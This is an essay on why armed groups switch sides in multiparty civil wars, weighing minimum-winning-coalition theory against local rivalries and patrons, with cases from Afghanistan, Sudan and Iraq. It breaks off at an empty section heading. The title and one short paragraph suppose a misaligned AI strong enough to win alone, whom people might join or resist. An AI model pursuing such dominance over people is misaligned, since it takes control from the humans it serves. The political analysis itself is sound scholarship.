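# Why armed groups switch sides in civil wars, and whether the logic of minimum winning coalitions applies to a dominant AI

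## Side-switching in civil wars: what happens and how often

Side-switching is the move of a whole armed group, or a faction of one, from one side of a civil war to the other. In May 1997, the Northern Alliance was defending northern Afghanistan against the Taliban. Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in this coalition, made a power-sharing deal with the Taliban, who then marched into Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he turned on them. MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* recounts that he had realised his group would have less power than he had hoped. His followers and two other ethnic groups from the area drove the Taliban back in a bloody battle.

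Any explanation has to cover both the decision to join an advancing enemy and the decision to leave him almost at once, and it has to apply to other countries too. The political scientist Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), examines Afghanistan alongside Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq, and treats switching sides as ordinary in multiparty civil wars, where at least three armed sides can ally with or fight one another. Such switches can have large consequences. In a discussion of the book, McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (2013), Costantino Pischedda recalls that a faction of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers broke away and realigned in 2004, which eased the government offensive that destroyed the Tigers by 2009. In Iraq's Anbar province, local insurgents abandoned al-Qaeda in Iraq for the American and Iraqi forces, and insurgent activity then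 fell steeply.

### Switching, splitting, deserting and fighting among allies

The current war in Sudan began in April 2023 between the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation. In October 2024 Abu Aqla Kaikel, a prominent commander allied with the RSF, defected to the army. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) describes his move as crucial to the army's recapture of Khartoum the following year. By November 2026 senior RSF commanders were defecting almost every week under an amnesty, bringing hundreds of fighters with them.

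Those later departures are both switches and splits. A group splits when it breaks into factions or when one faction takes it over. Christia calls this fractionalization and describes three forms. A faction may join an opposing group, as the RSF commanders did, so the enemy gains what the old group loses. It may form its own group, which divides the country's fighting strength among more groups. Or dissatisfied members may seize the leadership. Nobody has to leave in that case, but the group is weaker while the turmoil lasts. Any of these can lead other groups to reconsider their alliances and possibly switch sides.

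The term side-switching is also used for individual fighters. In *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) apply it to guerrillas in Colombia who joined right-wing paramilitaries. They used a survey of former combatants to compare these guerrillas with others who demobilised, giving up the war for government benefits, typically in exchange for information. Malik's decision was different because a commander who brings hundreds of men has something to bargain with and changes the odds for everybody else, while one guerrilla's departure scarcely alters the course of a war.

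Allies may also fight each other without anyone changing sides. Schulhofer-Wohl (2020), in *On-side fighting in civil war*, defines this as outright violence between armed groups that stand on the same side of the war's principal dispute, which is either about control of the state or about its borders. The Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front fought battles against each other while both were at war with Ethiopia's government for Eritrean independence. In Sudan the RSF and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement–North (SPLM-N), members of the same coalition, clashed in January 2026 amid mutual accusations of betrayal, as the conflict monitor ACLED reports in ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?*

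The principal dispute in a civil war is not always the most obvious one. In Yugoslavia in 1941, the royalist Chetniks and the communist Partisans both took up arms against the Axis occupation and were soon fighting each other. In Schulhofer-Wohl's view, they were never on the same side, because their civil war was over whether the country would be a monarchy or a socialist state.

How one classifies such fighting affects whether it counts as evidence against a theory. Pischedda lists the clashes between the two Eritrean fronts among the anomalies for Christia's theory, because the rebels were too weak to win yet fought each other as well as a stronger government. Schulhofer-Wohl holds that Christia's theory is about groups that switch to the other side, which neither front did, although he allows that the theory suggests a link between relative power and violence among allies.

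### Power, spoils and promises

An imaginary war helps explain the few terms used in arguments about switching. Three groups, A, B and C, have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the country's fighting strength, and for simplicity the stronger side wins.

Those percentages are the groups' relative power, meaning each group's share of the total fighting strength, which researchers estimate from troops, territory and similar indicators. A switch weakens one side and strengthens the other by the same amount. If C leaves A for B, A's side drops from 65 to 45 percent and B's side rises from 35 to 55, so C's 20 percent is enough to turn the losing side into the winning one. The journalist Dexter Filkins, in a passage that Christia reprints, describes Afghan battles in which the Taliban might have four thousand soldiers one day and half as many the next because the rest had joined the enemy.

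The winners afterwards divide the spoils: offices, territory, money and security. If A and C beat B, they can share out B's provinces and the ministries in the capital. In Sudan the spoils include gold mines, which the RSF has long used to pay for its operations.

C balances if it joins the weaker side, B, against the stronger side, A, as Bosnia's Muslims and Croats did when they fought together against the stronger Serbs at the start of the war in 1992. It bandwagons if it joins the stronger side or the expected winner, here A, as RSF commanders are now doing by crossing to an advancing army. Cameron Hudson, a former American official quoted by ABC News, says they are leaving to save themselves as the RSF's chances of retaking lost territory shrink.

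If C joins A, the stronger side, it faces a commitment problem, because A cannot bind itself now to keep a promise that it will later have the power and motive to break. A may offer C half the ministries and mean it, but once the two have beaten B, A will have more than twice C's strength and nobody will enforce the deal. C can foresee this while B is still fighting. In Christia's account, the weaker ally fears purges and political subordination after victory, and will often prefer to defect and prolong the war.

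A dominant side can win alone against all the others combined. A would be dominant with 60 percent of the strength, because B and C together would have only 40. But in real wars, greater strength does not guarantee victory. France had 400,000 troops in Algeria by 1956 against 15,000 to 20,000 regulars of the National Liberation Front, according to figures Pischedda cites, and it still gave up the country in 1962. A patron, meaning a government or other outside party that supplies a group with money, arms or protection, can shift relative power without any local fighter changing sides. In Sudan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army, while U.N. experts and others name the United Arab Emirates as the RSF's powerful ally, although the Emirates deny giving military aid.

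### How often alliances change

Christia's count covers fifty-three multiparty wars, defined as internal wars against the government of a sovereign state with at least 1,000 battle deaths in total and three or more warring groups inside the country. Such wars made up only a third of civil wars between 1816 and 2007, a figure that Oppenheim and colleagues take from Christia's book, but they have become more common.

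Forty-five of the fifty-three wars (85 percent) had at least one alliance change, and twenty-seven (51 percent) had three or more. The average was about 0.33 changes a year with each war counted equally. Weighting the wars by length lowers it to 0.25, because changes came faster in the shorter wars.

Splits were just as widespread. On average, 46 percent of the groups present at the start of a war split or underwent a takeover at least once, or 48 percent when wars with more groups are given more weight. Only six of the wars, 11 percent, had no split. The share of groups that split follows a roughly bell-shaped curve across the wars, so the average is not due to a few chaotic countries.

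These rates describe whole wars, so in a conflict with five or six groups, any one group may keep its partners for a long time even if an alliance changes every three years. Malik's two days are an extreme case. Alliance change is also a broader category than side-switching, because a pact can lapse without either partner joining the enemy. *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, a statistical article covering 1989 to 2007, uses a narrower measure, counting only moves between fighting for the government and fighting against it.

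Christia set the sample's threshold at 1,000 deaths partly because more intense conflicts are more likely to have many warring groups, so we can learn little from the figures about small insurgencies. The book's *Appendix* (2012) compares the fifty-three wars with the thirty-six multiparty wars in an earlier dataset by James Fearon and David Laitin and finds no significant difference on any characteristic tested. Zachariah Mampilly, another of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, still noticed the surprising omission of the twenty-year war between Sudan's government and the southern rebels, which had exceptionally deep and frequent splits and changes of alliance. Including it would presumably have raised the rates, if it changed them at all.

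### Why fixed identities cannot produce these rates

Shared identity can explain how groups line up at the start of a war, but it cannot by itself explain why they later switch sides. Observers often expect groups to side with their own kind, such as Christians with Christians against Muslims in Bosnia or Lebanon. But a group's religion, language and ethnicity change little during a war, so if identity decided alliances, they should last, and groups whose members share one identity should hold together. In this set of wars, 85 percent saw an alliance change and nearly half the groups split. Identity is even less able to explain a switch that is reversed within days, as when Malik's Uzbek followers joined the Taliban and then attacked them.

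The same reasoning applies inside a group. Christia finds that groups tend to split along regional or leadership divisions that existed before the war. Those divisions may show where a group is likely to split, but she attributes the timing to battlefield losses, which usually fall more heavily on some parts of a group than on others.

But these rates are evidence only against the view that identity determines who allies with whom. Two of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, Mampilly and Paul Staniland, call that view a straw man that hardly any scholar defends. Christia replies by naming several scholars, including Barry Posen and Chaim Kaufmann, who in her reading treat ethnic groups as cohesive actors once a civil war has broken out. Whoever is right, ruling out identity because it stays constant during a war does not show that groups switch sides because of relative power rather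 than something else that varies, such as a patron's money or a feud between two commanders.

It does not make identity irrelevant either. Christia grants in a later chapter, *Quantitative Testing on the Universe of Cases of Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), that ethnic and religious identities help to explain which groups form. The coalition in Sudan joined the RSF, whose core is Arab militias, to the SPLM-N, whose mostly Nuba communities had fought Arab groups aligned with the RSF. Shared identity can hardly have been the reason for it. Yet before the partners clashed in January 2026, SPLM-N units had reportedly refused to attack towns with largely Nuba populations, and ACLED interprets the episode as local and ethnic ties overriding leaders' decisions.

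### The explanations to compare

There are three competing explanations of side-switching. Christia argues that each group wants to be in the smallest coalition that can still win, because it then keeps a larger share of power and is less exposed to a stronger partner. Seymour argues in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, a study of Sudan, that in weak states, where little prevents a switch, groups change sides for material gain or for military support in local struggles. The third explanation is that loyalty, ideology and the rank and file limit which partners a leader can accept, however attractive the bargain.

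Christia told MIT News that groups keep realigning unless one of them is powerful enough to win on its own. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might one day be that powerful. People might then be reluctant to side with it because they feared how it would treat its helpers after winning, or they might join it because it was going to win anyway.

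## The view that groups seek the smallest coalition that can win

Christia's explanation of side-switching adapts an older idea about elections and parliaments. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians gather only enough supporters to win, because each additional supporter expects a share of the same winnings. Christia adds that an armed group's ally may destroy it after victory, a danger that parliamentary parties seldom face.

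### Riker's size principle

Riker called his claim the size principle. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, quotes it as a prediction that participants will create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The principle holds under four conditions. The game is zero-sum, meaning the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players can make side payments, so a leader can buy support with money, an office or a promise about policy. They are rational, which for Riker meant choosing the course with the larger payoff in money, power or success. And they have perfect information, so each knows what the others have done.

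The argument depends mainly on the zero-sum condition, under which winners gain only what losers give up. Suppose five people play a game in which any majority can make each loser hand over one coin. Three winners collect two coins, or two-thirds of a coin each. Four winners collect one coin, or a quarter each, and all five together would collect nothing because there would be no losers. So three winners have no reason to admit a fourth, and four winners have a reason to expel one.

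Riker looked for the same behaviour in American history. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party virtually disappeared, and nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans, a party with so many conflicting interests that it could satisfy none of them. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, drove some of its members out. The House of Representatives' choice of a president in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states, fits the theory more closely. In Riker's reconstruction, John Quincy Adams had nine states, Jackson seven, and Henry Clay and William Crawford four each. Clay was no longer a candidate, but he transferred his support to Adams, which gave Adams thirteen states, the smallest possible majority. Adams made Clay secretary of state and did not need to offer Crawford anything.

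Riker supposed only that these men saw where their advantage lay and acted as if they had calculated it, not that they knew any game theory. His proof is weaker than his examples. Damiani considers the proof too verbal and not really general, and notes that other scholars have challenged the principle on theoretical and empirical grounds.

War may also fail to meet the conditions. Riker named warfare among the settings he had in mind, but Richard Fagen, an early reviewer whom Damiani cites, thought the zero-sum condition suited legislatures better than international politics. Only one side in a civil war can hold the presidency or a given gold mine, so the war is zero-sum in that respect. But fighting also destroys things that the winners would otherwise have shared, and those losses are not zero-sum.

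### Why uncertainty makes coalitions larger

Riker accepted that real politicians lack perfect information, and he used an imaginary contest among 101 players, in which 51 are enough to win, to work out the consequences. Two camps have 48 loyal members each and five players remain uncommitted, so each camp needs three of the five. If a camp could be sure of its recruits, it would approach only three. But neither camp can see what the five are doing or know whether they will accept, so the camp with more to spend can approach four or five. If they all accept, it wins with 52 or 53 members. Riker inferred that the less leaders know, the larger the coalitions they try to build, and the more often the winning coalition exceeds the minimum.

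Damiani objects that the richer camp could just as well make a better offer to only three players. The allowance for uncertainty also makes the principle hard to refute, because an observer can explain any coalition that is larger than necessary by saying that its leaders misjudged the numbers. Riker's answer was to watch leaders who plainly know they have more support than they need and see whether they shed some of it. In a civil war, the equivalent would be members of a clearly winning alliance leaving or attacking one another before the enemy has surrendered.

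### Gamson's rule and a worked example

In 1961, William Gamson proposed a rule for how the winners divide what they win, which the size principle leaves open. As Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber restate it, each member of the winning coalition receives a share of its resources proportional to what that member contributed. A party that supplies a third of a government's seats in parliament would get about a third of the ministries. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) cites several studies of real cabinets that found such a linear relationship, which some researchers consider strong enough to call a law. That evidence comes from parliaments, so applying the rule to armed groups, which contribute troops and territory, is an assumption.

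This example again has three armed groups, but their strengths are slightly different. A has 45 percent of the fighting strength, B has 30 and C has 25, and a coalition needs more than 50 percent to win. Under Gamson's rule, the possible coalitions would divide the spoils as follows.

| Coalition | Combined strength | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | 60% | 40% | none |
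| A and C | 70 | 64.3% | none | 35.7% |
| B and C | 55 | none | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| All three | 100 | 45% | 30% | 25% |

B gets 40 percent of the spoils with A (30 out of 75) but 54.5 percent with C (30 out of 55). C gets 35.7 percent with A but 45.5 percent with B. B and C each do best with the other, so they ally and leave out A, the strongest of the three. A would prefer to ally with C, since it would then keep 64.3 percent, but C gets more with B.

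Every pair in the table is a minimum winning coalition, because it would lose its majority if either member left. B and C have the least combined strength of the three pairs, and Riker expected the smallest winning coalition to be worth the most to its members.

Rather than be left with nothing, A could offer C half the spoils, which is more than C gets from B under the rule. B could then raise its own offer, and so on. If the groups can bid freely, the prediction no longer holds. Riker himself noted that in the basic three-person game, theory cannot predict which pair will win, only that the two partners will split the prize equally. Gamson's rule gives a definite prediction because it excludes such bids. In a civil war, however, the commitment problem gives C a good reason to ignore A's generous offer.

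### Christia's theory step by step

Christia starts by assuming that every group wants to win the war and to hold as much political power as possible afterwards. This part of her argument applies Riker's principle to troops instead of votes.

Christia then adds the commitment problem, which researchers had mostly used to explain why governments and rebels so rarely negotiate peace. Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990, bargaining ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed otherwise. Christia applies the same reasoning to allies on one side of a war, who also have no outside enforcer. In her theory chapter, *A Theory of Warring Group Alliances and Fractionalization in Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), she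 argues that a good reputation hardly helps, since even a group that has seemed trustworthy can cheat its partners when relative power allows it.

A weak member may therefore leave an alliance because the alliance is winning. Suppose B and C fight A, as the arithmetic recommends, and drive it back, but B captures most of the ground and recruits most of the deserters. B now has 45 percent of the strength, A has 30 and C has 25. C's expected share of a joint victory with B has fallen from 45.5 to 35.7 percent, and B is nearly twice as strong as C. If C joins A instead, its share returns to 45.5 percent and its partner is only a little stronger. On Christia's reasoning C should switch, even though that prolongs a war it was about to win. If A then recovers its former strength with C's help, C will have the same reason to leave A.

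Alliances change more often when strength is divided more evenly among the warring parties. If three groups have 34, 33 and 33 percent of the strength, one group taking two points from another can change which is the strongest and whom the others should fear. If a government has 80 percent and two rebel groups have 10 each, the same shift changes neither. Christia therefore expects alliances to change more often in a war like Lebanon's, where the government was weak, than in one like Guatemala's, where it was strong.

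Victories and defeats also affect how well each group holds together. Christia argues that groups are more cohesive than alliances because their members trust one another more and their institutions can punish disloyalty. Victories strengthen a group's cohesion by persuading local leaders that they are on the winning side. Uneven battlefield losses weaken it and can split the group, which shifts relative power again. If A has 45 percent of the total power, B has 30 and C has 25, a faction with 10 of B's 30 points could join A and raise its share to 55 percent. A could then win alone, which is the only situation in which Christia expects the others to join the strongest side.

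In the last step, Christia holds, leaders who have chosen an ally for reasons of power look for a religion, language or other identity that they share with the new ally but not with the enemy. The stories they base on this identity show fighters which side they are on, and she thinks these stories motivate people more than open talk of relative power would. When the alliance changes, leaders replace the story. Mampilly doubts that followers accept such changes so readily.

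In Christia's theory, groups will try to side with the winner if they have "a credible guarantee that the winner will not strip them of power". They would rather win quickly with a strong partner, but they join the weaker side when they lack that guarantee. An outside power might provide one if it were willing to stay after the war and punish a breach. Otherwise, a group's best protection is to be nearly as strong as its partner, so that attacking it would be risky.

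Testing this against a real war requires knowing which coalitions could have won, and Pischedda, writing in McAllister and colleagues, thinks that Christia's case studies often leave this unclear. They usually show a weak member leaving as its alliance grew, but they do not always show that the ally it abandoned had become stronger than the ally it joined, or that no smaller winning coalition was available. Christia replies that definitive measurement is hard but that the book gives objective measures of each alliance's strength. Riker had a similar difficulty with uncertainty. If almost any alliance might have been the smallest winning coalition, a theory that groups seek that coalition loses much of its content.

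### A larger share and fear of the partner

In Christia's theory, groups want a larger share of the spoils and less exposure to a strong partner. Pischedda calls these two motives greed and security. In the war between A, B and C, both motives lead C to side with B, because B would leave it a larger share than A would and is less able to crush it.

Greed and fear don't always favour the same partner, though. If A offers C half the spoils, greed favours A while fear still favours B. If a patron can reliably protect C from its own allies, fear no longer matters, but greed still favours B, because C would get 45.5 percent of the spoils with B and 35.7 percent with A. Christia's rule about a credible guarantee concerns fear, since it implies that a group will settle for a place on the winning side once it knows that it will keep its power. A theory based purely on greed would predict that the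 group would keep looking for a smaller coalition.

Fear alone can produce large coalitions. Acemoglu and colleagues study a model in which the stronger side always wins, nobody can make binding promises, and members of a victorious group may then eliminate one another. The survivors share a fixed prize in proportion to their strength. Consider three players with strengths 3, 4 and 5. The players with 3 and 4 could together remove the player with 5, which would raise the weakest player's share from 25 to 43 percent. But the player with 4 could then remove the player with 3 and keep everything. The weakest player foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay together. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this result departs from Riker's principle, under which the two weaker players would ally.

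With four players, the result can be even further from the minimum. If their strengths are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the smallest winning coalition is the players with 2 and 10, who together have 12 of the 23 units of strength, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the other. In the model, the players with 4, 7 and 10 eliminate the weakest player and then stop. They have 21 of the 23 units, far more than they need. Their coalition lasts because none of them is stronger than the other two combined, and because in any pair that broke away, the stronger member would eliminate the weaker. For a group whose main concern is survival, the balance of strength among its allies can matter more than the size of the coalition.

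Real battles are less predictable than this. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) presents a related model in which the weaker side sometimes wins. Attackers with strength a beat defenders with strength d with probability a^α / (a^α + d^α), where α measures how much an advantage in strength matters. If α is 1, a side with 55 percent of the strength wins 55 percent of the time. If α is 3, it wins about 65 percent of the time. Whenever α is above 1, two players who have defeated a third then fight each other, because the stronger expects to gain, and the last survivor takes everything. The two weaker players may still join forces against the strongest, even though they know in advance that they will fight each other if they win.

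The war between A, B and C shows why. With α at 3, C has a 23.7 percent chance of ending up with everything if it helps B against A and then fights B. That is slightly less than the 25 percent of the benefits that C would get if all three stayed at peace, so C would not choose to start the war. But if B attacks A on its own, C can no longer choose peace. Joining B still gives C a 23.7 percent chance, while staying out and fighting the winner gives it 19.7 percent and joining A gives it 13.6 percent, so C joins B. B can foresee this and has good reason to attack, since its own chance of taking everything is then about 41 percent.

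In this model a third player, C, never joins the stronger of two fighters once the fighting has begun. If it did, it would risk defeat in the first battle, and if the pair won, it would certainly face the more dangerous opponent in the second. It does better to stay out and hope for an upset. Whether it should join the weaker fighter, B, depends on α. If α is 2, C's chance is 28.9 percent when it stays out and 24.5 percent when it joins B, so it waits.

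Polborn and Polborn had ruling committees in mind. In the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924, Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on those three. The fear should be weaker in civil wars. In the model, a loser disappears for good and two victors never share power for long, but a defeated armed group can retreat to its home region, rebuild and find new allies.

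### The cost of a longer war

Pischedda argues that the size principle applies poorly to civil war because superior strength takes time to bring victory, whereas a parliamentary vote decides the matter at once. Christia accepts that, other things being equal, a minimum winning coalition will take longer to win than a larger one. A longer war brings its participants greater losses and leaves more time for setbacks, such as a split in one of the groups or the loss of a patron. The closer a coalition is to the minimum, the smaller the setback that can end its majority. B and C together have 55 percent of the strength, so they lose their majority if a faction with 6 percent goes over to A. An alliance of A and B would still have 69 percent after the same loss.

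A group that considered all this would weigh a larger share of the spoils against a greater risk of getting nothing, and might often stay in an oversized coalition. Pischedda thinks Christia's conclusion follows only if groups care about the spoils and about exploitation by a strong ally, but disregard the losses from fighting and the danger of defeat. He calls that assumption "arguably heroic". Riker's argument about uncertainty supports him, since Riker expected politicians who were unsure of their numbers to recruit more partners than they needed.

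Christia replies that the theory weighs the harm of war against the danger of winning as the weaker partner. The stronger ally may destroy the weaker one after they win, so a weak partner that cares about its "survival as an autonomous entity" may do better to keep fighting.

This reply relies on fear rather than greed, and the example of A, B and C shows how much that matters. The table below uses Polborn and Polborn's formula with α set to 3. The second column gives the chance that the two allies beat the remaining group. The third multiplies that chance by the share of the spoils under Gamson's rule, assuming the partner keeps the deal. The fourth gives the chance of being the last survivor if the allies fight each other after winning.

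| Choice | Chance of beating the third group | Expected share if the partner keeps the deal | Chance of taking everything if the allies then fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B joins A | 96% | 38.6% | 22.0% |
| B joins C | 65% | 35.2% | 40.9% |
| C joins A | 93% | 33.1% | 13.6% |
| C joins B | 65% | 29.4% | 23.7% |

If partners keep their deals, B and C now each do better by allying with A. Their share is smaller, but the much higher chance of victory more than makes up for it. This reverses the earlier result, which ignored the possibility of defeat. If the allies will fight each other afterwards, B and C again do better together. With these numbers, fear of a strong partner can explain an alliance between B and C, but the wish for a larger share cannot.

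The result for greed depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. If α is 8, a coalition with 55 percent of the strength wins 83 percent of the time, and B again does better in the smaller coalition even when everyone keeps the deal, with an expected share of 45.4 percent against 40 percent with A. Riker's reasoning works best where a narrow majority almost settles the outcome, as it does in a parliament. Few civil wars are likely to be that predictable, which is a reason to give more weight to the part of Christia's theory about fear.

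However, the destruction caused by war can also favor small coalitions. Polborn and Polborn observe that if fighting destroys enough of what the winners would gain, two victorious allies may prefer sharing power to fighting each other. The weaker ally then has less to fear after the first victory, so an alliance that was once too dangerous may become attractive.

Christia's reply also assumes that strong victors turn on their allies often enough to make a longer war worthwhile for the weaker groups. Staniland, in McAllister and colleagues, asks why winners sometimes accept the groups that joined them and sometimes purge them, and finds that the theory does little to explain this. Where winners have usually kept such groups on, a weak partner would gain little by prolonging the war. Staniland also questions the assumption that a group can change sides freely, because its current allies may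 threaten or destroy it when it begins to leave. Fear of a strong ally, which Christia expects to make a weak group leave, may therefore make it stay.

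## The view that local rivalries and patrons decide

In Christia's account, armed groups compete for national power. But a commander in a remote district may have little chance of a ministry in the capital whichever side wins. He may care more about the next town, the road where he collects tolls and the neighbouring commander who wants both. Seymour explains side-switching in weak states by such local concerns rather than by the national balance of power.

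### Switching as an exchange

On this view, a switch is a trade between a faction and a larger army. Pischedda, writing in McAllister and colleagues, suggests analysing it in terms of supply and demand, and notes that most explanations cover only one. The faction wants money, weapons or protection. In return, according to Voller's *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, the government gets recruits who know the terrain, who cost less than regular soldiers and sometimes serve for weapons alone, and whose presence suggests that the rebels do not represent their whole people. Sudan's governments have bought such help for decades. According to Small Arms Survey (2010), they used locally recruited militias in the south, along the north-south border and in Darfur to fight their wars and spare the regular army.

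A weak state that is short of reliable troops has to hire armed groups, and it can seldom punish a group that leaves, because the group keeps its own men, weapons and territory. *The Grass Is Always Greener?* likewise predicts more switching where the state is weak, and also where many armed groups are already on the same side, presumably because they compete with one another. It adds that a group must be able to switch as well as want to.

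Suppose rebels hold 55 percent of a country's fighting strength and the government holds 45. Two of the rebel groups, D with 3 percent and E with 5, come from the same district, and each wants to run it. By Christia's arithmetic D should stay with the rebels, because they would still lead by 52 to 48 if it joined the government. But if the government gives D weapons worth another 3 points from its own stock, D outguns E by 6 to 5 and can take the district. On Seymour's view that is a good reason for D to switch, and it may switch back when the rebels make a better offer.

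Pischedda sketches one reason why D should worry more about E than about a government nine times E's size. When two groups recruit from the same population, the winner of a fight between them can absorb the loser's members and supporters, which a distant government can rarely do. The Tamil Tigers destroyed most of their Tamil rivals in 1986, while the Sri Lankan government was still the most powerful party in the war. The smaller of two such groups faces a more immediate danger from its rival than from the government, and the government may be its only available source of help.

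Not every group in that position can switch sides. Staniland, whose earlier work Voller discusses, found that governments struggle to attract defectors unless the rebels are already fighting one another intensely. He also pointed out that a shattered faction has nothing to offer and cannot hold off its rivals long enough to switch. The group most likely to switch is therefore one that is losing a local fight but has not yet been defeated. Voller describes governments as more active, often setting up militias to bring about defections as well as to organise men who have already defected.

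### Southern Sudan after 1991

The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) began its rebellion in southern Sudan in 1983. In August 1991 several commanders under Riek Machar, a Nuer, tried to depose the SPLA's leader, John Garang, a Dinka, and then formed their own faction. They demanded independence for the south, which the government in Khartoum was fighting to prevent, yet they were soon accepting weapons from Khartoum. According to Pischedda, the split and the realignment contributed to significant government battlefield successes in the following years.

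This case also involved a local rivalry. In the same discussion, Mampilly describes anti-Dinka feeling among other southern peoples as older than the project of southern unity that a mostly Dinka leadership was promoting. Khartoum could supply the breakaway faction against the SPLA without agreeing with it about the country's future.

Christia's theory can also explain the break. The SPLA held much of the south in early 1991, and a weaker faction might well have feared what the SPLA's leaders would do after winning. But that May the SPLA lost its main patron when the Ethiopian government fell, so one could equally say that the dissidents left a group in decline. Mampilly himself thinks power was certainly relevant to the southern divisions and that the war's ideological character explains few of them.

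The faction's later conduct is harder to explain as a search for the smallest winning coalition. If Riek had left because the SPLA was too strong, the government's advances should have given him a reason to return, but he did not rejoin the southern movement until 2002. In 1997 Khartoum signed an agreement with his and other southern factions and grouped their militias into the South Sudan Defence Force. The force relied on the government army for supplies and was internally divided.

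That reliance helps explain the long stay, since a force without its own ammunition cannot easily change patrons. Voller observes that serving in a government militia makes defectors more dependent on the government, which hopes to make their defection irreversible. This partly solves the government's own commitment problem, because it need not trust a former enemy who would have trouble fighting without it, but the defector has no comparable hold over the government.

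A peace agreement in 2005 gave the southern movement its own administration and a share of the oil revenue. The next year, a deal in Juba brought Paulino Matiep's Nuer militias, which had long sided with Khartoum, into the SPLA. Small Arms Survey (2008) reports that by mid-2007 significant numbers of Misseriya, an Arab people from whom Khartoum had recruited militias against the south, were camped north of Abyei and appeared to be waiting to join the SPLA. The arrival of a well-funded employer explains much more of this than shared identity does. Christia could reply that joining the SPLA had become safer because it was now the strongest force in the south and outside powers backed the peace.

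Buying loyalty is expensive. In *When Kleptocracy Becomes Insolvent*, de Waal describes South Sudan at its independence in 2011 as a "political marketplace" in which payments to soldiers and politicians consumed the country's revenue and left almost nothing for public services. Civil war followed in 2013. A writer for African Arguments argues that after the 2018 peace agreement, President Salva Kiir intended to build a national army only by forcing all the opposition's commanders to defect to him. Seymour also links side-switching to the prospects for state building, as well as to how long wars last and how they end. A government that buys its allies' loyalty has to keep paying after the war, and may have little money left for anything else.

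### The Anbar tribes

In the Iraqi province of Anbar, Sunni tribesmen fought the American occupation alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq. By 2006 al-Qaeda was killing sheikhs who opposed it and taking over the smuggling and road trade that some tribes lived on. That September a group of sheikhs around Ramadi turned against it. American forces gave them protection and weapons and later paid many of their men, under a programme that spread to other provinces as the Sons of Iraq. Pischedda considers this realignment a turning point for the whole country.

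Seymour's theory fits the case closely. The tribes had a local enemy in al-Qaeda, which was taking their income and authority, and a foreign army could supply what they needed to defeat it. Earlier revolts against al-Qaeda in the province had failed where American troops did not protect the rebels, so the rivalry alone had not been enough. This agrees with Staniland's view that a state encourages defection chiefly by protecting defectors.

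Christia's theory applies differently to Anbar and to Iraq as a whole. In Anbar, al-Qaeda had become stronger than its tribal partners, and they joined its enemies, as the theory predicts for a weak and frightened ally. Across Iraq, however, the tribes moved to the stronger side, the Americans and a Shia-led government. Christia expects a weaker party to do this only if it has a credible guarantee. American troops could provide one for as long as they stayed, and the government in Baghdad could not easily turn on the tribes during that time. But the Americans were also supplying wages and weapons at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which of the three the tribes valued most.

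Researchers disagree about what the bargain did to Iraq. Govinda Clayton and Andrew Thomson, whose study Voller cites, found that recruiting local men weakened al-Qaeda's ties to the population. Nicholas Sambanis and two colleagues argued that relying on a mainly Sunni force was likely to increase hostility between Iraq's communities and so harm peace and state building. Both could be right, since a patron may win a local war by strengthening groups that a later government cannot control.

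### Sudan's war since 2023

Armed groups in Sudan's current war have made several switches in quick succession. Each time, the group may have been leaving a losing side, a partner that had grown too strong or a local enemy, and often more than one of these fits.

Kaikel, whose return to the army helped it recapture Khartoum, had changed sides before. In August 2023 he took his militia, the Sudan Shield Forces, into the RSF, which then held much of the capital. That December the RSF overran his home state of Gezira. He went back to the army in October 2024, a few weeks after it opened an offensive around Khartoum. The army retook Gezira's capital, Wad Madani, on 11 January 2025. TIMEP's *Sudan War* (2025) stresses that civilians endured extreme violence from both the army and the RSF while warlords like him switched sides.

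Both times Kaikel moved towards the side that was gaining ground, which suggests that he was trying to join the winner. The second move was risky, though, because the RSF still held Gezira and most of Khartoum. Christia could therefore describe him as a weak partner who left the apparently stronger side and helped the other side win. A local motive is also plausible, since RSF fighters had been looting the region where he recruited.

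The SPLM-N moved in the opposite direction. It allied with the RSF in February 2025, a month after the RSF had lost Wad Madani. In March, according to ACLED, the army finished capturing Khartoum city and Bahri, which lies across the Nile from it. A group looking only for the expected winner would hardly have chosen that moment. Balancing against an advancing army explains the choice better, and so far the case supports Christia's argument.

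Events in South Kordofan, the SPLM-N's home ground, suggest a simpler reason. From June 2023, RSF troops surrounded the town of Dilling on the east and north, and the SPLM-N on the west and south. The two groups shared a local enemy, the army's garrison, about twenty months before they became allies. The SPLM-N had also fought the army in South Kordofan between 2011 and 2016.

The alliance helped the SPLM-N against one local enemy but evidently created new local quarrels. In March 2026 two allied Nuba clans, the Atoro and the Shawia, fought over land in Kauda, the SPLM-N's political capital. The Atoro had also refused to let the RSF use their land for mining. ACLED reports that in May the SPLM-N ordered its Atoro units to surrender their weapons and burned Atoro villages in the clashes that followed.

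#### Saffana and Al-Goba

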